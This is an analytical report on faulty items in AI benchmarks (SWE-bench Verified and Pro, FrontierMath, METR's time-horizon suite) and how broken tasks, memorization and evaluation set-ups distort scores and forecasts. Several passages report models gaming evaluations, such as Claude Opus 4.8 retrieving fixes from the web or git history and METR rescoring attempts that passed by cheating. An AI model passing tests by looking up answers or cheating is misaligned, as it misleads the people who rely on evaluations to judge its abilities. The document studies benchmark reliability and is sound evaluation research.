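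Anthropic repeated the comparison at every level of strictness. At its reference setting, which removed 8–15% of each benchmark it examined, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorization was not a primary explanation for the improvement. It also pointed to gains on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data.

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at programming than Opus 4.6, but weak evidence about how it passed the flawed tasks. The reference setting would have removed between 40 and 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Mythos Preview passed at least 51 flawed tasks. It could therefore have passed most or all of those by recall and still have a wide lead on the remaining tasks.

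Anthropic's method also has particular trouble with narrow tests. Any repair that passes them has to resemble the human repair in some arbitrary detail, and the auditor can't easily tell whether the model remembered that detail or guessed it. Anthropic found that the two older models did worse as it added the suspicious tasks back, while Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same. It acknowledged that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder ones.

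The blog post *How good is Mythos?* (2026) goes further and argues that Anthropic's conclusion is probably incompatible with the known faults in SWE-bench Verified. It treats 83.6% as the most a model could fairly score without memorization, cheating or luck. That limit is too low, because a model could also infer what a faulty test requires, and some tests may have been flagged as faulty by mistake.

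The post objects more strongly to the auditor. It reads Anthropic's chart as showing a median memorization probability of 42% on SWE-bench Pro and 35% on SWE-bench Verified, although Pro's makers had chosen projects less likely to be in training data. Either Pro was more contaminated than people thought, or the auditor's probabilities were unreliable. The chart also seems to show a score of 84.8% on SWE-bench Pro, seven points above the 77.8% that Anthropic reports elsewhere.

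The post also cites a simulation by K. Matthew Dupree in which all of a model's gains came from memorization, yet the model still passed a test like Anthropic's. A detector that misses many memorized repairs leaves them in the filtered benchmark, where they still inflate the score. The simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't show that it did with Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?* suggests giving the model only the task description, without the code, and asking it to explain each repair, which would be a more direct test of recall.

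Ofir Press, a co-creator of the original SWE-bench, rejects the claim that public benchmarks are invalid because models have trained on the answers. He argues that scores start near 0%, so models can't be reciting the solutions (Press, 2026). This is a fair point about early models, but it is weaker for models released years later, after the tasks and solutions had spread across the web. OpenAI probed for this and found several of these later models reciting solutions.

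Recall probably explains a substantial share of the passes on flawed tasks, because earlier models from three companies readily recited details of the benchmark, but the size of that share is still unclear. Results for each of the 82 tasks would help to estimate it. A model that infers the requirements should do much better when they are guessable than when they are arbitrary, whereas recall should help in both cases.

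### The same problem in SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built from larger changes to software projects. Its human solutions average about 107 lines of code across four files, according to Hanks's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026). Its 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in their own products, and so perhaps from training on it. When OpenAI tested for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. Other organisations also relied on the benchmark, including the Center for AI Safety, which charted progress since GPT-4o in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

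The day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, many of which had tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let invited users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another project, the tests preserved a bug that made an operator meaning "is not one of" behave like "is one of", so a model that wrote the operator correctly would fail.

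OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by reading the project's code and running its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and formed their own judgement before seeing the filter's analysis.

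The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. The engineers put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

The faults included overly strict tests and missing requirements, as in SWE-bench Verified, but also misleading instructions and tests that incomplete work could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) gives an example in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

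Even 34.1% may be too low, because neither group of reviewers checked a sample of the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If 5% of those were also broken, the total would rise to about 37%. The filter may have been especially likely to miss lenient tests, since it relied partly on records of models' failures and models rarely fail lenient tests. The LessWrong audit drew its tasks at random, which may be why lenient tests were so prominent in its findings.

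OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result because its GPT-5.5 was far behind Anthropic's best model on SWE-bench Pro, where R&D World lists its score as 58.6%. But other audits also found serious faults. A commenter on the LessWrong post checked the whole benchmark and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two counts are close to the upper end of that range, at 23% and 25%, if tasks with lenient tests are excluded.

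### How a model scored 80.3%

The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks, but the agents judged only 531 tasks sound, and the engineers only 482. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'.

Lenient tests explain part of the excess. They were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. The table adds these tasks to the sound ones, on the assumption that the model passed every task in both groups.

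| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks with lenient tests | 30 | 69 |
| Highest score from these alone | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Further passes needed to reach 80.3% | 26 | 36 |
| Other broken tasks | 170 | 180 |

The model must have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks, depending on the count, whose faults should have made them hard or impossible to pass. Undiscovered lenient tests among the supposedly sound tasks can't explain these passes, because the calculation already assumes the model passed all of those tasks. The true number was probably higher, since few models pass every sound task. A model that passed 90% of the sound tasks would have needed to pass about 47% of the other broken tasks, by either count.

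Some models looked up the answers instead of working them out. Hyrax (2026) describes a study in which Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix from the web or from the project's git history, the record of past changes to the code. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

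The retrieved repairs accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14. The model could evidently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Retrieval also depends on the set-up. Anthropic reported 69.2% for the same model, much closer to Cursor's restricted result, so we can't tell from Cursor's study how much retrieval contributed to the 80.3%. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying repairs from the history.

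VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve reviewed verdicts from SWE-bench Pro's graders and found about a third of them incorrect. Goargula AI News (2026) gives the error rates as 8.5% for accepting wrong work and 24% for rejecting correct work. These figures add up to about a third only if both are shares of all the attempts Datacurve reviewed, in which case the errors lowered the average score by about 15 points. Datacurve published the audit to promote a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so its estimate needs an independent check.

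Part of the rise since the first scores also came from changes in how evaluators ran the benchmark. Scale Labs obtained the original 23.3% with GPT-5 and the SWE-Agent scaffold. Hanks notes that older runs had a spending cap and a 50-turn limit, while newer runs have no spending cap and can use 250 turns. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* reports that the 80.3% score came from Anthropic's own scaffold, and that the best score on Scale's standard scaffold was 59.1% in June 2026. Measured in log-odds, the rise from 23.3% is 2.6 if it ends at Anthropic's score and 1.6 if it ends at Scale's, although those two scores come from different models as well as different scaffolds.

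Scale AI does not appear to have publicly answered OpenAI's audit. The LessWrong commenter who had checked the full benchmark reported the faults to its makers and got no reply. Scale's description of its method still includes a step in which people refine unclear tasks to make sure they are solvable.

### A slowdown followed by a surge

The record score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 0.35 in log-odds in the six months before OpenAI's first audit and by about 1.3 in the six weeks after. Flawed tasks can produce both the slowdown and the surge if m is steady at first and then rises.

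Suppose that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, and that Mythos Preview passed 98% of the sound ones. The true success rate then rose from 89% to 98%, while m, the pass rate on flawed tasks, rose from 38% to 73%. Sound tasks contributed 7.3 of the 13.1 points between the two models' scores, and flawed tasks contributed 5.8. A forecaster who credited the entire jump to better programming would have overestimated the rise in the true success rate, and one who trusted the plateau would not have expected a jump.

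Mythos Preview's lead over the trend depended heavily on the benchmark. *How good is Mythos?* put it ten months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Verified, but about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro and only one or two months ahead in general ability. The lead on SWE-bench Verified was so large largely because the long plateau had flattened the trend line that the post used for comparison.

These distortions grow when forecasters convert scores into time horizons. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* (2026), one commenter's method, based on estimates of how long each SWE-bench Verified task takes people, gave a 50% time horizon of 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. Another commenter calculated that this implied a doubling time of about 24 days. The most recent figure from METR, the research group that produces the best-known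 time-horizon measurements, was 4.3 months.

The first commenter had never published the method because the benchmark seemed likely to level off well below 100%, and the method could give almost any result unless the level was known. With a ceiling of 83.6%, Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% would have meant a true success rate of 97% if it had passed only sound tasks. The method would then have given it a longer time horizon than the 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview, and the apparent leap between the two models would have disappeared.

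On SWE-bench Pro, even the direction of the distortion is unclear. By the engineers' count, a model that scored 80.3% could have passed between 70% and 100% of the sound tasks. The low figure assumes that it also passed every broken task. If the first model to lead the benchmark, at 23.3%, passed all the tasks with lenient tests and none of the other broken ones, it passed 21% of the sound tasks. Rising from 21% to 70% is a gain of 2.2 in log-odds, while rising to 90% is a gain of 3.5. The published scores give a gain of 2.6, so they could have made progress look either too fast or too slow. Forecasters would need separate scores for the sound and broken tasks to find out which.

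## FrontierMath: what correcting the answers did to the scores

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, allows a more direct test because Epoch AI corrected the faulty problems and ran models on the new version, v2, which it released on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar.

### How the benchmark grades an answer

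Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath. More than 60 helped to build the benchmark, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from the consultancy Digital Applied. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and that the hardest take several days. Twelve problems are public. The scores below come from the private problems, which numbered 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4 in the original version.

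A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer, usually a large integer or symbolic expression. The grader runs the function and gives one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise, regardless of the reasoning.

The makers chose this kind of answer so that guessing would almost never work, and Digital Applied puts the chance of a lucky guess below 1%. Even a strong model will therefore almost certainly fail a problem whose answer key is wrong. In one public problem, the error was in the statement. Several models correctly solved the problem as stated and got 281718171540, which did not match the expected answer because, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains, it was the right answer to the wrong problem.

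The pass rate on flawed items, m, should be close to zero, though a model may sometimes infer what the author meant.

Grading only the answer also lets a model pass with less mathematics than the problem's author intended, and correcting the answer keys doesn't prevent this. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by Jay Pantone that models solved with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, though he considered the solutions valid.

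### How the error estimate rose from 7% to 42%

At release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer key or a faulty grading script. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) records that by October 2025 the organization knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but allowed for 10% to be safe. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. A month later, version 2 of the benchmark addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

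That final figure covers 147 of the 350 problems. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5, together 43% of the 300. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, together 38% of the 50.

The 2% figure counted only the errors that Epoch AI had happened to come across. The 10% figure was a guess that included a safety margin, but the true rate was more than four times as high.

Digital Applied reports that early human reviews found that about one problem in 20 needed correction. Those reviewers probably missed so many errors because checking an answer independently means solving the problem, which can take a specialist days. Reading the author's solution is much faster, but a reviewer who follows the author's reasoning can easily miss a small mistake.

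Models were no help at first. All six that took the benchmark at its launch solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so a failure said nothing about the key. That had changed by early 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3. If it failed every flawed problem, between 81% and 88% of its failures were on flawed problems. (The range depends on how many of the ten public problems had errors.)

Epoch AI used AI to examine the whole benchmark, and people reviewed the results. Even if all of the roughly 117 flags from May (a third of the 350 problems) were valid, the later work found about 30 more faulty problems. In October 2026, Epoch AI extended the effort to other benchmarks with an auditing project called Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026) introduced the project in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

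### Old and new scores

Digital Applied's most striking comparison is for GPT-5.5, whose Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5%. Digital Applied took the two scores from secondary leaderboards and press reports, and Epoch AI's announcement of v2 doesn't include the pair. But both scores fit the sizes of the private problem sets. 35.4% is 17 of 48 problems, and 72.5% is 29 of 40, which fits if one of the 41 problems went ungraded.

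The table gives the Tier 4 scores of four systems on both versions. The middle column, calculated for this report, shows how removing seven problems would alone have affected each score, assuming the system had failed all seven.

| System | Original version | After removals only | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 14.6% (7 of 48) | 17.1% | 19.5% (8 of 41) |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 41.5% | 72.5% (29 of 40) |
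| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% (19 of 48) | 46.3% | 78.0% (32 of 41) |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 47.9% (23 of 48) | 56.1% | 75.6% (31 of 41) |

Only GPT-5 Pro's old and new scores both clearly come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the model's original score as six problems solved, and a grading fix in January 2026 added a seventh. For GPT-5.5 Pro, *FrontierMath Tier 4* on LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, takes the new score from Epoch AI's data file but names no evaluator for the old one. Google's system ran without the usual limits on computing power in the original test, so its two scores are not strictly comparable either.

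Corrections alone can't quite explain the rise in GPT-5.5 Pro's score. It passed 19 problems on the old version and 32 on the new one. At most 12 of those 32 had been corrected, so at least 20 were unchanged, one more than its old total. One extra problem is well within the normal variation between runs. More surprisingly, GPT-5.5 Pro must have solved nearly all the corrected problems, unless it did much better on the unchanged ones than it had on the old version, where it solved at most about two-thirds of them.

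A likely reason is that the audit, like the one behind *HLE-Verified*, was best at finding wrong answer keys on problems that models could already solve. The old GPT-5.5 scores might also have come from different settings or evaluators. Google's system has no such anomaly, since 23 unchanged problems and 8 corrected ones would add up to its new score.

Correcting the answers hardly changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 Pro overtook Google's system, but only by one problem. The gaps between models changed much more. GPT-5.5 Pro led GPT-5 Pro by 25 points on the original version and by 58 on the corrected one.

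### What removing and correcting did to difficulty

A corrected problem stays in the benchmark, and models can still get it wrong because they can't solve it. If only the answer key was wrong, the problem remains as hard as its author intended, but a change to the wording can make it easier or harder. Removing problems can make the benchmark easier, because the hardest ones may be those whose right answer nobody could establish.

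Removals barely affect scores in Tiers 1–3, where Epoch AI removed fewer than 2% of the problems. In Tier 4, it removed seven problems, or 14%. If all seven had been repairable and GPT-5.5 Pro had failed every one, it would have scored 67% instead of 78%. Removal could account for up to 11 points of its new score, although the true effect is probably smaller.

After a grader is fixed, saved answers can be regraded, but fixing a problem's statement means running models again. In January 2026, Epoch AI repaired a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem and the statement of another. For the corrected statement, it reran only the models that had scored above 10% on the tier. That saved money, but weaker models were still marked as failing a problem they had never been given in its correct form.

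The new keys appear to be reliable, at least in Tier 4. LLM Reference lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that began on 29 September 2026, which means the model matched every key it faced. Claude Opus 5.5, from a company with no access to the private problems, scored 95%. These scores would be weaker evidence if the auditors had adopted models' answers as the new keys without human review.

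### The trend on each version

GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro have scores on both versions and came out about 200 days apart, in October 2025 and April 2026. The table is based on a straight line in log-odds through the two models' scores on each version of Tier 4.

| | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.3 | 2.7 |
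| Line reaches 90% | May 2027 | July 2026 |

Scores rose twice as fast on the corrected version, and the projected date for reaching 90% was more than ten months earlier. That projection was only slightly early, since Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in a run that began on 30 August. The trend on the original version also projected a score of 90%, but that score was probably impossible there. If no model could pass a flawed problem, the highest possible score on the original version was between 60% and 65%.

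A trend based on two points is fragile, and with so few problems each gain has a standard error of about 0.5. But Tiers 1–3, which have six times as many problems, show the same pattern. GPT-5 scored 29% there in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro a few months later, a gain of 0.9 in log-odds. Between 162 and 172 of the 290 private problems were sound. If we count only those and assume that the models passed no flawed problems, the scores become about 51% and 87%, a gain of 1.7 to 2.0 in log-odds.

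So Tiers 1–3 were close to saturation when the best published score was still 50%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 87% is probably a little too high. The later GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 87.7% on the corrected version, which suggests that GPT-5.4 Pro had passed some flawed problems.

Changes to the test also affected the old trend. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit to let models process up to ten times as much text. GPT-5 scored 25% under the old limit and 29% under the new one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%, but ten of its failures on the 290 problems were software errors that persisted through at least ten retries.

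Human scores need the same correction. Digital Applied cites a competition at MIT in which about 40 strong undergraduates and experts attempted 23 problems from Tiers 1–3. They averaged 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by someone. If those problems had the same error rate as the rest, about ten were flawed, and the average on the correct ones was closer to 33%. Comparing the published 19% with a model's score on v2 exaggerates the model's lead.

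With Tier 4 nearly exhausted, Epoch AI has turned to problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) collects 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This means there is no answer key that could contain errors, although a conjecture could still be mistranslated into Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four systems scored zero.

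### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this at the time, and *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that Epoch AI should have told them more systematically. In the original version of the benchmark, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions.

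Epoch AI uses the held-out problems, whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have, to test whether OpenAI's models have an unfair advantage. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro also did better on the held-out problems in Tier 4, solving 50% of them and 18% of the others.

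The audit makes these comparisons harder to interpret. If the flawed Tier 4 problems were mostly in the shared group, they would have lowered the score on that group and could have hidden some benefit from access. But the wrong answer keys also allow a better test for memorisation, because a model that had memorised OpenAI's copy of the solutions would give the same wrong answers.

GPT-5.5 Pro's Tier 4 scores make it unlikely that memorised wrong answers contributed much to its original result. If several of its 19 passes on the original version had come from such answers, it would have needed an even larger improvement on the unchanged problems to reach 32 on the corrected version. Results for each problem would show whether this happened, particularly in Tiers 1–3, where the two versions share many more problems.

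### Which problems were within reach in October 2025

The errors also change the meaning of an October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. At the time, the best score in a single run of Tiers 1–3 was 29%. Epoch AI wanted to know how many problems any model had ever solved, on the theory that later models would soon solve those problems reliably. Guessing doesn't work on FrontierMath, so even one pass in many attempts should reflect real ability.

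Epoch AI first ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 39% after four and 46% after all 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, with the last adding only 1.5 points, so Epoch AI judged that the share would level off below 50%. As a check, it picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but GPT-5 solved none of them.

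Adding 95 runs of other models and set-ups brought the total solved to 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other runs had. To estimate what unlimited repetition would add, Epoch AI allowed 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent together and 6 for all the other models, which gave a cap of 70%. Allowing for errors in another 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20%, or 58 problems, were sound but beyond these models.

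That sum no longer works, because a cap of 70% and an error rate of about 42% add up to more than 100%. Either the cap was too high or models had passed many flawed problems. Models had solved 165 problems, about as many as the 162 to 172 sound ones. If no model had passed a flawed problem, the models of October 2025 had already solved nearly all the sound problems.

Models had probably passed some of the flawed problems. Each flawed problem among the 165 they had passed means one more sound problem that no model had solved. For 58 sound problems to have been unsolved, models would have to have passed nearly half of the flawed ones at least once. This seems unlikely because the answers are so hard to guess, so the 20% figure was almost certainly too high.

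The 57% count is still correct because it only records what passed. The 70% cap also holds for scores on the original version, where GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 50%, but it doesn't hold for ability. The best models scored 87% or more on the corrected version eight months later, though part of that apparent improvement came from correcting the answers.

The corrections also change how the flattening in the GPT-5 runs looks. If GPT-5 passed only sound problems, it had solved about half of them in a single run and around 80% after 32 runs. Returns were bound to shrink as it ran out of problems that could be passed. For the same reason, the extra 1,000 attempts are weaker evidence than they seemed. Even if models had passed a fifth of the flawed problems at some point, about 98 of the 125 unsolved problems would still have been flawed, as would about eight of the ten that Epoch AI picked.

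Epoch AI also noticed that 140 of the 165 solved problems had been solved in at least two of its six groups of runs, and inferred that models from different developers have similar skills. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because only about 170 problems were possible to pass. The size of the remaining overlap depends on which problems each model solved.

The same data would show whether later gains came from solving familiar problems more reliably or from solving new ones, which is the question the analysis was meant to set up. A corrected problem can look like a new success on v2 even if GPT-5 answered it correctly in 2025 but was marked wrong under the old answer key. Epoch AI could find these cases by regrading the answers saved from the 127 runs if only the key changed, but it would have to rerun the 2025 models on any problem whose wording changed.

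## How revising the task set changed METR's time-horizon trend

In January 2026, METR revised the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR repaired faulty tasks and added new ones at the same time, so either change could have made progress look faster. Epoch AI, by contrast, mostly kept the FrontierMath problems and corrected their answers.

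### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

METR's tasks range from choosing which file probably contains a password, which takes a few seconds, to programming projects that take more than a day. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes METR's method, which starts by giving each task a length. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task and times their attempts. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task's length is 2 hours. If nobody has completed the task in a timed attempt, a researcher estimates its length.

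Each AI model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and an automatic grader passes or fails each attempt. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff look for attempts that passed by cheating and rescore them. Similar tasks are grouped into families, and METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n so that large families don't dominate.

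METR next fits an S-curve for each model. The chance of passing a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The fitting program chooses the values of h and β that make the model's results most likely. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

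80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has h = 120 minutes and β = 1. The chance of success then simplifies to h/(h + t), so the model passes 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a shallower slope of β = 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would fall to 12 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long models take to do them, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of passing each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. METR gets the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' horizons against their release dates.

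### What broken tasks do to a horizon

Suppose some share of the tasks at every length reject all correct work. The table shows the task lengths at which the success rate of the example model (h = 120 minutes, β = 1) would then cross 50%, 80% and 99%.

| Broken tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 73 seconds |
| 0.5% | 119 minutes | 29 minutes | 36 seconds |
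| 2% | 115 minutes | 27 minutes | none |
| 10% | 96 minutes | 15 minutes | none |

With 10% of tasks broken, the 50% horizon falls by a fifth and the 80% horizon by half. With 2% broken, even a perfect model could not pass 99% of tasks of any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. One of the original paper's lead authors, writing for METR, therefore says that measuring a 99% horizon requires label noise far below 1%. It would also require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths. A 99% success rate on 300 tasks allows three failures, and three broken tasks would account for all of them. METR's suite has 228 tasks in total, and METR reports only 50% and 80% horizons.

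A constant share of broken tasks does not change the doubling time in this example, because it lowers every model's horizon by the same proportion. Time horizons are therefore more robust than a trend in log-odds, which flattens as scores approach the ceiling. But the time-horizon trend bends if broken tasks are more common at some lengths than at others. If all short tasks were sound but 30% of long ones rejected correct work, a true horizon of 4 minutes would be measured correctly, but a true horizon of 10 hours would be measured as 4 hours, which is 1.3 doublings too low.

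### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also updated 53 tasks, of which 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. The removals and updates mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, and tasks that models could pass by cheating.

METR removed or redefined 55 of the original 170 tasks, or 32%, even though it had confirmed that a person could complete them all. That check rules out impossible tasks, but it doesn't show that the grader accepts every correct solution or that a model can't cheat. Only about 102 tasks stayed unchanged, which is less than half of the new suite.

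| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2019 is a weak test of the revision because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both versions of the trend use the old estimates for those models. The new points fit a straight line slightly less well than the old ones.

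For models since 2023, the revision raised the estimated annual growth in time horizon from 4.6 times to 6.9 times. METR defines a one-month task as 167 working hours. If the horizon started at the original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 (289 minutes) and doubled every 165 days, it would reach one month about 28 months after Opus 4.5's release. With the revised estimate of 320 minutes and a doubling time of 131 days, it would reach one month after about 21 months.

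The choice of starting year matters even more. After the revision, the post *METR Time Horizons* put current growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and said this suggested short timelines to AGI. But the original suite's 109-day doubling time since 2024 already implied tenfold growth a year. The revised suite's 89-day doubling time implies 17-fold growth.

METR's original estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had a 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, so the new estimate of 131 days is barely inside it. That interval allows for an entirely new draw of tasks. Since the two suites share many tasks, a change this large is more surprising than the interval suggests.

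### Separating repairs from additions

The trend became steeper because time-horizon estimates for older models fell while those for newer models rose. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while those for o3 and Opus 4.5 rose by 29% and 11%.

The revision cut the time horizon of the later of the two GPT-4 versions from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, which greatly increased the measured growth from that model to Opus 4.5. The horizon grew 34-fold between them on the original suite and 89-fold on the revised one. The difference is about 1.4 doublings, of which 1.2 come from GPT-4's lower horizon.

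In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data and let tasks' difficulty for AI vary freely with the time humans take to complete them. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, though elsewhere it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon is in the range where difficulty hardly changes, so its drop may reflect quite a small difference in measured ability.

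METR also changed its testing software from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect. It ran three models on both suites with both systems, which isolates the effect of the software. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
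| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With either software system, the new tasks lowered the horizon of GPT-4o, the weakest model, and raised that of o3, the strongest, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed. On the old tasks, switching software alone cut GPT-4o's horizon by a third. METR nevertheless considers the software's overall effect relatively small, and on the new tasks the two systems gave similar results.

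These comparisons don't separate the effects of repairing tasks from those of adding new ones, but the direction of each model's change offers a little evidence. Repairing a task that had rejected correct work should raise a weak model's horizon, so the fall in GPT-4's horizon must have other causes, such as the removal of tasks that models could pass by cheating, corrected human times, the new software, or added tasks that are hard for their length. Repairs could explain the rise in GPT-5's horizon, but so could added tasks that are easy for their length. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, part of the faster trend is a change in what the suite measures.

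METR has published the data for both suites, so other researchers could fit the trend to the 102 unchanged tasks, then refit it after adding the repaired tasks, and again after adding the new ones. If the doubling time since 2023 was already close to 131 days on the unchanged tasks, neither the repairs nor the additions would be the main cause of the change in the trend.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. The post *how to game the metr plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 had their horizons. In a sensitivity analysis published in March 2026, METR found that leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop was almost entirely due to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning tasks.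 Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

### Why failures on very easy tasks tilt the curve

Opus 4.6's horizon also depends on its results on tasks that take people only minutes. METR refitted the model's curve as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although these hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

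A failure affects the fit more when the curve predicted a high chance of success. The fitting method gives each failure a penalty of −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted success rate. The penalty is 0.7 when the predicted rate is 50% and 6.9, about ten times as much, when it is 99.9%. A few careless mistakes on easy tasks, or a few easy tasks with faulty graders, therefore make the fitted curve shallower, so that it predicts more such failures.

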